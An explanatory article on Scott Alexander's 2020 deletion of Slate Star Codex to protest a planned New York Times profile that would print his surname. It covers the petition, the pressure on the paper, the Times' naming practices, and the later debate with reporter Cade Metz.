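# The shutdown of Slate Star Codex over a planned New York Times profile (2020–2021)

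## The blog, the planned profile and the deletion of June 2020

Slate Star Codex (SSC) was a blog on medicine, science, politics and artificial intelligence. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote it under his first and middle names from February 2013 until June 2020, when he took the whole site down and left one post in its place. In that post he wrote that a New York Times reporter was preparing an article about the blog and meant to print his surname. Thousands of readers petitioned the paper to leave the surname out, and no article appeared that year. In January 2021 Alexander returned under his full name, Scott Alexander Siskind, with a new blog called Astral Codex Ten. Three weeks later the Times published the article, by the same reporter, Cade Metz. Metz and his critics were still arguing about the affair in 2024.

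### The blog and its readers

SSC had 1,557 posts when Alexander deleted it, by his count in *Still Alive*, the Astral Codex Ten post that announced his return. Many were long reviews of medical or social-science research, and he also published book reviews, political essays and short stories. In March 2020 he reviewed the studies on face masks and concluded, contrary to early guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that masks probably protected the general public under some conditions. He told the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, that the blog drew roughly 20,000 visits a day and 100 to 1,000 comments per post.

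Many of those commenters belonged to the rationalist community, a movement that formed around SSC and an older group blog called LessWrong. Its members want to reason better, and many of them worry about the risks of advanced AI. Alexander often wrote about those risks. His best-known essay on the theme, "Meditations on Moloch", describes situations in which everyone acts sensibly but the group gets a result nobody wanted, and argues that people should think about AI risk in the same terms.

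Alexander never worked in the technology industry. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, he attributed his following there to the blog's interest in scientific and technological progress, "especially artificial intelligence". Journalists who wrote to him about how important his readers were most often named Paul Graham, the software investor. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, the rationalist blogger ZMD (2024) asked Metz what public interest the surname served. Metz replied that Alexander was influential, and noted that OpenAI had mentioned SSC in its response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

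Metz covers artificial intelligence and other technology for the Times. Some of the people he approached in 2020 already knew and liked his work. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas and a friend of Alexander's, wrote in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that he had trusted Metz since his coverage of Google's quantum computing experiment.

### How the story began

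According to Alexander, the planned profile began with a fan of the blog, who admitted telling a Times reporter that it was interesting and would make a good story. Nobody else has confirmed the tip, but it would be an odd thing to invent, since it undercuts the more sinister explanations that many of Alexander's supporters preferred.

A commenter on Aaronson's blog wondered whether the Times was retaliating for Alexander's post against paywalls on news sites, but he published that post on 4 June 2020, after reporting for the piece had begun. Another commenter there pointed out that Jacob Falkovich, a rationalist blogger, had dated his own interview for the piece to 1 June. A LessWrong commenter also reported hearing from Metz that day, with questions about the rationalist community and its overlap with Silicon Valley but no mention of SSC. The commenter offered to answer by email but not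 by phone, and heard nothing more.

The story may have started out broader than a profile of one blogger. Falkovich, commenting on the 2024 interview, said he had talked to Metz "before he pivoted the story to be about Scott". The blog was part of the story no later than June, when, as Aaronson (2021) recalled in *A grand anticlimax*, Metz told him the subject was Alexander, SSC and the rationalists together.

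Aaronson spent hours on the phone with Metz and suggested people for him to call. As word spread, many rationalists became convinced that a takedown was coming. The economist David Friedman, a frequent commenter on SSC, told the Free Beacon about online discussions and a Zoom meeting on how to handle the article. Aaronson thought Metz had good intentions and tried to calm everyone down by vouching for him. Alexander seems to have agreed, as he and others Metz had interviewed told the Free Beacon that they did not think Metz wanted to write a hit piece. None of this preparation dealt with Alexander's surname. Friedman said that Alexander's anonymity never came up when he spoke to Metz, and Alexander said he was "ashamed" of how little he had prepared for the issue.

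### The conversation about the surname

Alexander (2020) wrote in the farewell post that he had spoken to the reporter in the week before the deletion. By his account, the reporter described a mostly positive piece about SSC as a gathering place for people in tech and about how its writers had been ahead of the curve on parts of the coronavirus pandemic. Eight months later, after the published article had turned out very differently, Alexander wrote that he did not know whether this pitch had been true. Aaronson provided some outside support for it, recalling that Metz said in June that the rationalists' early warnings about Covid were part of why he wanted to write the piece.

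Alexander told the Free Beacon that he opened the interview by asking whether the article would include his real name, and that he and Metz "didn't get past our argument on that subject". Metz asked his editor, then told Alexander that the article could not run without the name. The Desk (2020), a media news site, described Metz as dismissive, but Alexander said that Metz told him he was really sorry, "and I believe him".

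Alexander then spent days pleading with Metz. In CoinDesk's *'I Failed Terribly at Keeping My Identity Secret'* (2020), an interview from 1 July, he said he had begged Metz many times and at great length, warned him that he would delete the blog if the Times used the name, and deleted it only after Metz refused. He later apologised to the Times for giving so little warning, explaining that he had feared the paper would publish if he gave it more than a day.

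In June 2020 this account rested entirely on Alexander's word, because Metz did not respond to the Free Beacon and a Times spokeswoman would not discuss unpublished work. In the 2024 interview, Metz said that finding the surname had taken him less than five minutes, that Alexander had objected on grounds of professional ethics, and that the paper withholds facts about influential people only for a really good reason. He defended the decision to print the name and did not deny having made it, which settles the central claim. The editor's ruling, the days of pleading and the one-day ultimatum still rest on Alexander's word alone, although he did invite CoinDesk to check the pleading with Metz, which would have been a risky offer if he had made it up.

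### The deletion

Alexander took the blog down on the evening of Monday 22 June. Some accounts and the audio version of his farewell post give the date as 23 June, probably because evening in California is already the next day in universal time. The post's headline began "NYT Is Threatening My Safety By Revealing My Real Name". Alexander did not name Metz in the post.

In July, The Verge's *Silicon Valley, Clubhouse, and the cult of VC victimhood* cited a source "familiar with Times' reporting" who said that "not a word" of the story existed when the blog disappeared. The source is anonymous, and the claim makes Alexander look hasty, but it fits with what he told CoinDesk on 1 July, that Metz was still interviewing people. It is also compatible with his main complaint, since a reporter can decide to include a name long before writing anything. But it does mean he was wrong to think the Times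 could publish overnight, which was his reason for giving so little warning.

### His reasons

Alexander gave two sets of reasons in the farewell post, which The Daily Wire's *New York Times Says It Will Out Blogger* quotes at length. The first concerned his work. Psychiatrists try to limit what patients know about their doctors' personal lives, and Alexander's patients ranged "from far-left anarchists to far-right gun nuts". He thought it plausible that some of them could not work with him normally once he was a national news figure. He also worried that his clinic would decide he was a liability and let him go, which would leave hundreds of patients in a dangerous position while their care was rearranged.

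The other set concerned his safety. He had received death threats "in small numbers", according to the New Statesman (2020). Someone on an anti-psychiatry forum had offered a bounty for information that could bring him down, though the moderators quickly removed the offer. Angry readers had phoned his workplace posing as dissatisfied patients to get him fired. Someone in the SSC community had been the victim of swatting, a false emergency report meant to send armed police to a person's home, and connected it with using a real name on the blog.

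Alexander published no evidence for the threats, the bounty or the phone calls. The swatting is better supported, because a CoinDesk editorial linked to an earlier SSC post about it.

David Gerard argued in *CoinDesk’s new scammer identity protection rule* that Alexander's surname had never been a secret, since he had used it in public for years and had published SSC material academically under it. Alexander conceded most of this, but he was concerned about people who started from the surname. A reader of the blog could find his surname in a minute or two, but a patient or employer who searched for the surname mostly did not find the blog. An article in the Times would have connected the two for anyone who looked him up. Whether the surname was still hard to trace to the blog in June 2020 is less clear than he made it sound, because two commenters under Aaronson's post searched for the surname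 and reported opposite results.

Aaronson doubted the professional argument. He asked whether it would be so terrible for one psychiatrist to have a public persona, and what Freud or Jung would have made of the rule. He still thought the Times should respect Alexander's choice.

### Why he cared so much

The reasons in the farewell post don't quite explain the size of the reaction, and Alexander more or less said so in January 2021. He made a much weaker case than the June post's headline had, writing that he did not have "particularly strong arguments on any of these points". He thought the people threatening him were probably harmless, and that anonymity made him feel "safe and comfortable" but was probably not necessary to keep him alive. He also felt bad about having recruited so many people to his cause on what might look like false pretences.

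Alexander wrote that he had kept a blog under his real name in the early 2010s. When he interviewed for the psychiatry post he most wanted, the interviewer had found the blog and asked pointed questions about whether having one made him irresponsible and unprofessional. He said that nothing on it was controversial and that the interviewer objected to a psychiatrist blogging at all. He lost that post and several others he had thought were safe. American medical graduates get their specialist training through a yearly matching process, and he went through one round without getting a place. He nearly gave up on medicine.

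Before the next round he deleted the blog, removed what he could from the web and started again under his first and middle names. He left up some older material that carried his surname, so that a casual search would find that instead of his new writing. The next year he got a job. After that, he wrote, he had a strong sense that his career "hung on this thread of staying anonymous".

This too is his own testimony, but he told CoinDesk a shorter version in July 2020, well before he needed to explain himself to disappointed supporters. In his February 2021 statement he muddles the history slightly, describing one continuous blog that he began in college under his first and middle names and leaving out the one under his real name. He seems to have shortened it for newcomers arriving from the Times article. The history explains his reaction, which surprised even his friends, and helps explain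 why the Times did not expect it. In a September 2020 update carried by the SSC Podcast (2020), Alexander said that before the deletion he had avoided "coming on too strong" about privacy because he expected people to use it against him.

### The deletion as a bargaining move

Alexander also hoped to dissuade the Times from publishing by taking away the article's subject or, failing that, by making the article embarrassing to run. *SSC vs. NYT* (2020), from the blog 200 Proof Liberals, reproduces the key passage of his farewell post: "If there's no blog, there's no story." He added that any story the Times did run would at least have to discuss its "strategy of doxxing random bloggers for clicks". (Doxxing means publishing someone's identity or private details against their will.) He kept a backup and offered to restore the blog if the Times promised to leave out his name and rethink how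 it treated bloggers.

Carrying out a threat like this hurts the person who made it. Alexander lost nothing by threatening to delete the blog, and the threat might have worked. Once Metz refused, deleting it meant losing his readers and some income, with no guarantee of anything in return. Someone thinking only about that one encounter would back down, and an opponent who expects this can safely ignore the threat.

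Alexander answered in January 2021 that "iterated games sometimes require a strategy that deviates from apparent first-level rationality". In game theory, an iterated game is one that the same players play repeatedly. Other players risk more by trying to push around someone known to accept an occasional loss, so gains in later rounds can make up for that loss.

It's not obvious that this was an iterated game. Alexander had one surname to protect, and once the Times had printed it there would be nothing left to bargain over. The argument works better for bloggers in general. The Times will write about other pseudonymous people, and a painful episode with one of them might make its editors more careful with the next, which was roughly Alexander's second demand. He told the Free Beacon that week that the principle mattered to him as well as his own case, but he also said that he had only just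 started worrying about it. A simpler defence is that the negotiation was still open as long as the article was unpublished and the backup existed. Anyone can say they value privacy, but few people would take down seven years of work over a mild preference, so the deletion showed the Times how much he cared. Aaronson called it "the most credible signal imaginable".

CoinDesk asked Alexander whether the deletion was a publicity stunt. He denied it and said he had first warned Metz privately. If that account is accurate, it is a good answer, because Metz could have prevented the deletion by agreeing not to publish Alexander's name.

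The deletion put little pressure on the Times because the paper didn't need the blog much. Copies of the posts survived elsewhere, and Metz had already done many of his interviews. The deletion also strengthened the case for writing about Alexander, because his influence became "super clear after he deleted his blog", as Metz said in 2024. The paper's journalists may not have understood it as a plea to withhold his name. According to Alexander, they spent the following week interviewing people who disliked him, and his contacts in the news business thought they might have concluded that he had something to hide.

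Metz had told Alexander that using real names was Times policy and that he couldn't change it. If so, threatening Metz was close to useless, and a day gave anyone above him very little time to reconsider. The pressure had to reach the editors and come from more people than one blogger. In the farewell post, Alexander asked his readers to email the paper's technology editor, Pui-Wing Tam.

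## The petition and the pressure on the Times

Within days of the deletion, Alexander's supporters were emailing Tam, collecting signatures and cancelling subscriptions, and some people in the technology industry were calling for a boycott of the paper's reporters.

### The petition

Three rationalists, among them Ben Pace and Rob Bensinger, set up a petition on its own website. The writer Sarah Haider and Tanner Greer, who blogs at The Scholar's Stage, had independently organised another, and the two groups combined their petitions. The joint petition urged the Times to respect Alexander's request "to not reveal his real name" in the planned piece. It made no other demand, so the Times could have agreed to it and still published everything else Metz had.

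In *The Framers and the Framed* (2021), Greer described himself as a conservative who liked SSC but had never read it religiously. He helped organise the petition because he thought a major newspaper should not make an anonymous writer choose between writing online and his profession.

Paul Graham and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed the petition early. Other signatories included Scott Aaronson, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the philosopher Peter Singer and the economist Scott Sumner.

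The published counts differ mainly because they come from different dates. The petition had over 6,000 signatures after its first few days. Alexander put the number at 7,500 in January 2021, on Astral Codex Ten, and Aaronson put it at 8,000 a month later. Both later figures are round and neither man said when he had checked, so a final total between 7,500 and 8,000 fits all three counts. Fake names were probably rare, because the organisers read every name before adding it and looked into the doubtful ones. About as many people signed the petition as filled in SSC's long annual reader survey, a group of the blog's most committed readers that Greer put at about 7,000. That is a large number for a blog but small next to the audience of the Times.

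### Cancellations and the interview boycott

Alexander counted 513,000 readers of the farewell post, or about 65 for every signature. Website counters usually count visits, so the number of separate readers was probably lower. The attention led trolls to post his surname wherever they could, and he wrote that he had "Streisand-Effected" himself, meaning that trying to keep it private had publicised it. One LessWrong commenter had anticipated this and suggested spreading false surnames to confuse anyone who went looking.

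Nobody has published a reliable number of cancelled subscriptions. In January 2021 Alexander wrote that the Times's customer service agents had started greeting callers with "Is this about that blog thing?" The next month he guessed that the number was "hundreds (thousands?)". The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* reported that a Times employee had warned the customer care department about a possible spike, but that was a precaution taken in the first day or so. The Times had millions of subscribers, so even a few thousand cancellations would have made little difference to its income.

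Cancelling subscriptions was still a more sensible tactic than getting angry online. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, a widespread online row brings readers to the article and may reward the paper for running it. Greer disputed the accusation that the Times was exposing bloggers "for clicks". He wrote that the paper makes most of its money from subscriptions, and that its writers care far more about their standing with other writers than about traffic. If he is right, Alexander had misread the motive, but his readers could still hurt the paper financially by cancelling.

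The interview boycott came from people Alexander called "various tech figures". He had hinted at this kind of leverage when he asked readers to mention in their letters if they were important in tech and the technology section might want their goodwill. A commenter on Aaronson's post about the deletion urged people to cancel their subscriptions, refuse to talk to Times reporters, explain why in both cases, and write civilly to Tam and to the standards editor, Philip Corbett. The commenter also passed on a tip to call the plan "outing", since journalists might take that word more seriously than "doxxing".

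It is unclear how many people refused interviews, or for how long. The tactic also had a drawback, because if friendly sources wouldn't talk, the reporter could still interview unfriendly ones. Aaronson instead spent much of the day after the deletion talking to both sides, hoping to broker a friendly resolution.

### The emails and the harassment

Alexander had asked his readers to be polite. He didn't know whether Tam had been involved in the decision, and he told them, "I will be very sad if you are a jerk to anybody."

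Some readers published the letters they sent to the Times. Zvi Mowshowitz (2020), a rationalist blogger and a friend of Alexander's, posted his under the title *New York Times, Please Do Not Threaten The Safety of Scott Alexander*. He asked how publishing the name would benefit the public, and warned that many of the best writers on the internet read SSC and would hold a lasting grudge against the Times. Another reader replied with his own letter, in which he accepted that a newspaper might rightly unmask a blogger who advocated violence, but said he would boycott the Times if it unmasked Alexander. Both letters are civil, though both contain a threat of sorts. They are a poor guide to the letters that weren't published, because their writers were happy to make them public.

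The number of emails was a problem even when their tone was fine. In January 2021 Alexander apologised for sending "a three to four digit number of emails" to the work inbox of one ordinary person, which he thought was "probably pretty harrowing". He had assumed that Times editors, like presidents and senators, had staff to sort their mail. In the same post he also apologised for the one-day ultimatum.

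Greer found it harder to sympathise with editors who complained about angry emails. He argued that a Times journalist has enormous power over the people in a story, and that editors will handle that power carefully only if communities can impose consequences on them. But consequences deter only if they reach whoever made the decision, and Alexander had sent his readers to Tam without knowing whether she had made it.

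A harsher accusation appeared the same week on a forum for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and overlaps with the rationalists. The post, *Slate Star Codex, EA, and self-reflection*, accused SSC's community of harassing Tam and Metz, and alleged that several people had threatened to release their addresses or attack them. A commenter replied that the evidence was five tweets from people with tiny followings, and that the overwhelming majority had done what Alexander asked. The commenter also thought the technology editor of the most powerful newspaper in the world was a fair target for public complaints.

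The commenter did not deny that the tweets were bad. Probably a few people made threats and most supporters didn't, but public tweets can't show what Tam and Metz received privately. Alexander had left Metz's name out of his post, but it was on the SSC forum on Reddit within a day. Aaronson also named Metz, but insisted that he was not to blame and that invective against him would be "wrong and counterproductive".

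### The argument inside the Times

By Tuesday 23 June, Times employees were arguing about the blog. The Daily Beast obtained messages from "newsroom-feedback", an internal Slack channel with more than 2,000 members. Several people from the technology and product teams asked why the paper was doxxing Alexander, and noted that his cause was spreading on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. One hoped that the reporters did not intend to print the full name of someone with "several damned good reasons" to use a pseudonym. Other employees answered that this was not doxxing, because the word generally means exposing someone to encourage harassment.

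Staff objections were already contentious at the Times. Earlier that month, many of its journalists had revolted over an opinion column by Senator Tom Cotton, who wanted to send troops to the protests against police brutality, and the opinion editor, James Bennet, had lost his job. The episode showed that staff objections could influence the paper. But much of the newsroom had objected to the column, whereas Alexander's allies were mostly people with no role in the journalism, and some reporters and editors already resented their interventions.

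Reporters also argued about the case, according to Alexander, who heard about it from people at the paper. Some doubted that he needed anonymity, saying that everyone gets death threats online and that he had not shown his were credible.

It's hard to tell how much the campaign influenced the Times. In January 2021, Alexander wrote that the paper had done "the right thing" and decided not to publish the article. In February, after the article came out, he wrote that the paper had only "backed off briefly as I stopped publishing". If the second account is right, his decision to stop publishing may have mattered more than the campaign.

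### Theories about the paper's motives

Many supporters believed the Times meant to harm Alexander. Some thought it wanted to crush a competitor or punish him for criticising the news business, and others that it was trying to cancel him for his politics. In January 2021 he told them that their "conspiracy theories are false".

A commenter on Aaronson's blog proposed one version of the political theory. On 16 June Bari Weiss, a Times opinion editor whom many of her colleagues disliked, had tweeted Alexander's defence of the physicist Steve Hsu. The commenter wondered whether the article was a response to that, but dropped the idea because Metz had interviewed Jacob Falkovich on 1 June, before the tweet. Later in the thread the commenter revived it, suggesting that Metz might have started work earlier but his editors could have decided to print the surname after Weiss's tweet.

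The dates allow this. But according to Alexander, Metz took the question to his editor after Alexander raised it in their interview, the week before the deletion, which is a more ordinary explanation for the timing.

Alexander's evidence against a planned attack was that he had heard from most of the people Metz interviewed. They were mostly sympathetic to him, and so were the questions. He thought the likeliest explanation was a rule about real names that some departments enforced more strictly than others, and that he had been unlucky in his department. (He did accuse the paper of retaliation in February 2021, but for his protest against the rule.)

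Greer also called the talk of hit jobs "silly and conspiratorial". Prestigious papers do go after chief executives and politicians, he wrote, but Alexander was nowhere near that important. He quoted the journalist Elizabeth Spiers, who thought the reporter was probably working on six other stories at once. That doesn't rule out a grudge by one editor, but nobody has produced evidence of one. Alexander had come to much the same conclusion in January. The main emotion he picked up from the Times was annoyance that he was making a fuss, which he found more infuriating than hatred.

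### Charity and pressure

Alexander had long urged his readers to follow the principle of charity: if you can't see how anyone could hold a view, you should consider that you may not have understood it. Some rationalists on LessWrong thought the community was now failing to do this. One of them, posting as ricraz, wrote that it was terrible to see Alexander driven off the internet, and also terrible if his readers "immediately leap to the conclusion that the NYT is being evil or selfish". He suspected that if the community could cancel the Times, it would do so without first listening to the paper's reasons.

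Another commenter answered that charity is a rule for debates, and that the Times was not debating anyone. The commenter argued that the paper had given no reason except a policy it often ignored, and that its silence was evidence it had no good one. This is a weak inference, since the paper routinely refuses to discuss articles it hasn't published. A third commenter recalled that Slate had printed the real name of a blogger called hilzoy in 2009, apparently out of journalistic habit, and then left it up because it was not a factual error. "The press does not hate you, nor does it love you," this commenter concluded, which is close to what Alexander wrote in January.

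Others defended the pressure whatever the motive. One wrote that institutions seldom correct mistakes whose consequences fall on other people, and that the community was far too weak to do the Times serious harm. Someone replied that it is dangerous to push as hard as you can on the assumption that you can't hurt anyone. The emails confirm this, because one employee received pressure that the Times as a whole could easily absorb.

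The philosopher Agnes Callard objected to the petition itself. She had argued in a Times opinion piece that philosophers should not settle their disputes by petition, and she now extended the argument to anyone committed to public reason, because a long list of names puts pressure on people without giving them a reason to change their minds. In *A reply to Agnes Callard* (2020), the LessWrong writer Vaniver answered that different people respond to different things, politicians to votes and merchants to money, and that a newspaper editor who has announced a decision without giving reasons has not invited a philosophical argument. Vaniver added that if the editor doubted that pseudonyms mattered to the community, thousands of signatures were good evidence that they did.

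Callard joined the discussion and maintained her position, but admitted that she had no adequate account of the difference between persuading people and giving them incentives. One commenter proposed that persuasion changes someone's beliefs about the consequences, while an incentive changes the consequences themselves. By that test, the cancellations and the boycott were incentives, but the petition was mostly persuasion, because it showed the editors a harm that their plan would cause with or without the petition.

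Some signatories were uneasy. One worried that a petition is a "symmetric weapon", which works as well for a bad cause as for a good one, and suggested adding a clause deploring newspapers that give in to online mobs. Vaniver conceded that the people who had attacked Bennet over the Cotton column were doing basically the same thing, but thought that a community that never speaks up gives up influence to those who do.

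### Silicon Valley and the press

Some observers were more interested in Alexander's readers in the technology industry than in Alexander himself. Poynter (2020), a journalism institute, described the hashtag #BoycottNYT as a flare-up in a growing fight between Silicon Valley and the media, which had begun over money and was now about values. Journalists blamed technology companies for damaging public information with opaque algorithms, while people in technology saw the press as a moralising old guard clinging to its remaining power. Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, a technology journalist's newsletter, later called the Times article one of the "proxy wars" that would continue until investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen said clearly where they stood on liberal democracy.

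This reading fits the interview boycott well, and even the Slack argument, where the paper's own technology staff took Alexander's side. It fits the petition less well, because most of the best-known signatories were academics and because Alexander also heard from far-left and transgender bloggers with their own reasons to fear exposure.

Greer thought both sides were using the affair. Times journalists could imagine they were holding big tech to account, and the investor Balaji Srinivasan, a prominent critic of the press, could present a careless story as an East Coast crusade against Silicon Valley. Greer thought few of SSC's readers had ever wanted to be proxies in that fight. Srinivasan emailed Alexander some "very creative suggestions" for dealing with journalists, which Alexander joked he couldn't use while the Geneva Convention remained in force.

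## The Times' naming policy and the case for and against printing the surname

The petition in effect asked the Times for an exception to the policy Metz had cited, but nobody outside the paper knew exactly what the policy was.

### What the policy was

In June 2020 Eileen Murphy, the paper's top communications executive, told The Desk that the Times did not comment on what it might publish. She added that its goal in reporting on newsworthy or influential figures was to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can". Murphy did not mention real names or address Alexander's complaint that his surname wasn't relevant, and she declined to say whether the reporter had consulted an editor.

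Philip Corbett, the standards editor, had written about names in more detail in 2017. He explained that journalists do not normally name victims of sexual assault and face hard decisions about children, people worried about their safety, and people who may not realise what publicity will do to them. He wrote that because "no set of guidelines can cover every situation", editors try to balance fairness and privacy against their chief goal of telling readers what they know. That sounds like case-by-case judgement, which is hard to reconcile with telling Scott Alexander, who was worried about his safety, that policy left no choice.

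The paper's strict rules on anonymity concern sources. In a 2016 memo that Poynter (2016) printed in full, the executive editor Dean Baquet, his deputy Matt Purdy and Corbett called anonymity "a last resort", for newsworthy and reliable information that the Times could not publish otherwise. They required a senior editor to approve every use, and worried that readers can't judge the motives of an unnamed source, who may be using the paper to push an agenda.

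This worry hardly applies to the subject of a profile. Alexander had published his opinions under the same name for seven years, and his surname would not have helped anyone judge them. (He would also have become a source if he had given Metz a full interview.) Jackson (2020) drew the same distinction in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, suggesting that the Times might have applied its threshold for anonymous sources to Alexander without thinking much about the consequences.

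Alexander's supporters looked for a written rule about naming subjects. 200 Proof Liberals found only a policy that allowed anonymity for good reasons. The LessWrong post *Does the New York Times have written policies?* listed six public documents and noted that the paper's ethics handbook referred to "the Rules of the Road", which seemed to be private. The handbook, *Ethical Journalism*, leaves interpretation to department heads and senior editors, most notably the standards editor, so if the paper had a written rule about names, someone above Metz could probably have made an exception.

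Four Times journalists emailed Alexander to sympathise and to explain the paper's standards. He reported on Astral Codex Ten that they gave four "totally different explanations", disagreeing about whether Metz was following the rules, flagrantly violating them or not subject to any. Alexander suspected that the rule made exceptions only for a few sympathetic categories of people, such as sex workers.

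The four sympathisers who emailed Alexander are not a fair sample of the Times newsroom, and he summarised their emails without publishing them. But apparently none of them quoted a firm rule, which would have been easy to do if one existed. Most likely the Times had a strong habit of printing real names, and its editors made exceptions when they saw fit.

### Metz's defence

The Times never published a separate explanation of its decision. Metz gave the fullest defence to ZMD in 2024. He said Alexander's name would be a non-issue if he were "just some random guy in the street", but the reporting had shown that he was influential. Once someone is worth writing about, Metz said, the paper withholds facts only for a really good reason, such as the person being in a war zone or "really in danger". He said the paper had held "countless discussions" about Alexander and decided that his case didn't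 qualify.

Metz recalled Alexander arguing that printing the name would violate his professional ethics. "But that's his issue, not mine," Metz said, because Alexander had chosen to be a very popular blogger while working as a psychiatrist. Metz also considered the name obvious, since he had found it in under five minutes. He argued that the Times "ceases to serve its purpose if we're leaving out stuff that's obvious", and that the effort to tell people the truth fails once a paper starts holding things back.

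The countless discussions seem inconsistent with a policy that nobody could change, though Metz may have cited a rule in June and the editors debated it only after Alexander deleted the blog. Metz's summary of Alexander's objection also leaves out safety. According to The Desk, an early version of the farewell post said the reporter answered Alexander's security concerns with "I have enemies too", a line Alexander soon removed. If the exchange happened, Alexander had raised the one kind of reason that Metz says the paper respects. The editors could still have decided that a small number of death threats posed far less danger than a war zone.

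A bigger problem with Metz's argument is that it explains why the public should be interested in Alexander, when ZMD had asked what public interest the surname served. One commenter on the interview complained that Metz never said why he needed the name to criticise Alexander's ideas. Another thought this set the wrong standard. They wrote that reporters can reasonably ask why they shouldn't print a name, and called the idea that nobody may learn your name without your consent "pretty novel".

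A commenter familiar with British newspapers offered a better version of Metz's last point, saying that if a paper wrote about a mysterious figure and two searches turned up his name, they would think much less of the journalist. This concern is legitimate, but an editor can reduce the harm to the journalist's reputation by telling readers that the paper is omitting the surname at the subject's request. Someone else replied that a newspaper can easily discuss Charlie Sheen's influence on film without mentioning that his legal name is Carlos Estévez.

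### Alexander's reply

Alexander had answered much of this in January 2021. Several journalists had written to him to explain their profession's view. They said that reporting means revealing things people would rather keep private, and that reporters have long tried to identify people like Deep Throat, the Watergate informant, and Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. Perhaps a blogger with enough important readers becomes a fair target too.

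He didn't accept this. The public could know that he was a psychiatrist in his thirties in Oakland, as his About page had said for years, but he argued that it had no right to his name. He wrote that most people don't set out to be influential, but start a blog that a few people read, and then a few more. "If influence takes away your protection, then none of us are safe." He joked that Paul Graham would have to be a kind of basilisk, able to strip people of their rights by looking at them for too long.

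This argument is convincing when applied to Alexander's readership, because a blogger doesn't choose who reads him, but weaker when applied to his influence, because the public has good reason to examine someone who shapes how powerful people think. Examining that influence, however, mostly meant reading his posts and talking to his readers, and Metz could do both without printing the surname.

Alexander also thought the Times wrongly assumed a right to expose him unless he proved that he was a perfect victim. He believed he had a right to anonymity by default, and that the paper had to make "an affirmative case" for taking it away. He compared his position to being told that someone would kick him in the groin unless he produced a doctor's note predicting permanent damage.

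This is why Alexander could admit that anonymity probably wasn't strictly necessary for his safety and still believe he was in the right. Metz's standard requires serious danger, which Alexander didn't face, so under it the admission nearly ends the argument. Alexander thought wanting to feel safe and comfortable was enough unless the newspaper gave a reason to override it, so the admission did little to weaken his case.

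Neither standard works well as a general rule. Taken literally, Metz's standard would let a newspaper print a prominent person's home address, since that is also accurate information and often easy to find. Alexander allowed an exception for a "compelling public interest", but he didn't say how anyone would recognise one, and the people with the most to hide will often be the keenest on anonymity. Writers are also more accountable for what they write when they use their real names. A strict right to anonymity would stop other people from repeating a fact.

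200 Proof Liberals proposed that editors weigh the news value of a name against the harm of printing it, without giving the subject a veto. The blog cited a Washington Post story as a case where the harm was greater. The story named a woman who had worn blackface to a party two years earlier, and she lost her job. The blog concluded that Alexander's surname wasn't worth printing either, unless the story was really about his identity.

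Jackson was more cautious. He couldn't see why the name was integral to the story, but he warned that Alexander's defenders were relying on Alexander's word and that the Times might have a reason it hadn't disclosed. Metz had the chance to give one in 2024 but didn't mention anything the surname had revealed, such as a hidden conflict of interest, so the case against printing it is stronger.

### How easy the name was to find

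Jackson needed about 30 minutes to find the surname and thought many people would need no more than five. In the comments under the 2024 interview, one of Metz's critics compared his argument to a burglar boasting about how quickly he had picked a lock. Another commenter called the comparison silly because the name was extremely easy to find and people often learned it by accident. The journalism professor Penenberg (2020) gives a fairer example in *Privacy vs. The Public's Right to Know*, from a handbook for New York University. He writes that a reporter can look up someone's mortgage or view their home on Google Earth, but that doesn't make it ethical.

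If a name is easy to find, printing it does less harm and less good, because strangers and curious readers can already get it. So for people who started from the blog, being able to find the surname in five minutes hardly strengthens the case for or against printing it.

Alexander worried that patients who searched for his surname would find his blog. Metz's five-minute search went the other way, from the blog to the surname, so it doesn't show how easily patients could have done this. A Times article containing both names would probably have appeared near the top of those patients' results for years.

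Editors at the Times understood this kind of harm. In 2017 the paper published photographs of the children of a lawyer who had died after struggling with drug addiction, but withheld their names. According to iMediaEthics' *Why NYTimes Used Photos but didn't Name Children of Lawyer who Overdosed*, the editor Jesse Pesta explained that this would keep Google searches from permanently linking the children to the story. Children have a much stronger claim to protection than a famous blogger, but Pesta's reasoning about search engines is the same as Alexander's.

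It isn't obvious that the link should have stayed weak. One of ZMD's commenters argued that patients can't easily judge the quality of therapy, so they may have a legitimate interest in their psychiatrist's public life, especially if he were, say, a white supremacist politician. Another replied that this would matter to a journalist writing about Alexander's medical practice, which nobody was doing. Metz never claimed to be informing patients, so the argument can't explain his decision, but it is a reason not to see patients' ignorance of Alexander's public life as purely a benefit.

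Alexander's argument also weakened somewhat over the summer. His protest led trolls to post his surname widely, so by autumn a Times article would have done less to link it to the blog than it would have in June.

### Other people with pseudonyms

Alexander's supporters often cited the Times' treatment of Virgil Texas, a host of the left-wing podcast Chapo Trap House. A 2020 Times article used that name, explaining that "he lives and works under that pseudonym". The article also left out the name of a host's former girlfriend, who worked in media and was scared of the podcast's fans. 200 Proof Liberals added that the Times uses the pseudonyms of the artist Banksy and the novelist Elena Ferrante, and calls Lady Gaga by her stage name.

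These examples rule out a blanket policy of printing legal names, but they don't show that Alexander's case was the same. Texas used his pseudonym for everything, so it was effectively his name, while Alexander practised medicine and published papers under his surname. That difference also supports Alexander's objection, because he had a separate working life that the article could disrupt. Robby Soave, in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, called the decision unfair "or at the very least inconsistent", and the evidence for inconsistency is stronger than the evidence for unfairness.

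A 2018 article about Apple News is harder for the Times to explain. The paper described how the app's editor in chief and her deputy chose the top stories for every iPhone in the United States, Britain and Australia, but it withheld the deputy's name because Apple asked it to "for privacy reasons". The Washington Free Beacon's *NY Times Grants Anonymity to One of the World's Most Powerful News Editors* objected that almost everyone would like privacy, and then used LinkedIn to narrow the deputy down to one likely man. Metz's rule would have required the opposite decision, since the deputy was influential, his name was easy to work out, and he faced no stated danger. The Times probably agreed to Apple's request to get access. Apple had allowed the interviews only after "extensive negotiations", whereas Metz could read Alexander's blog without his permission.

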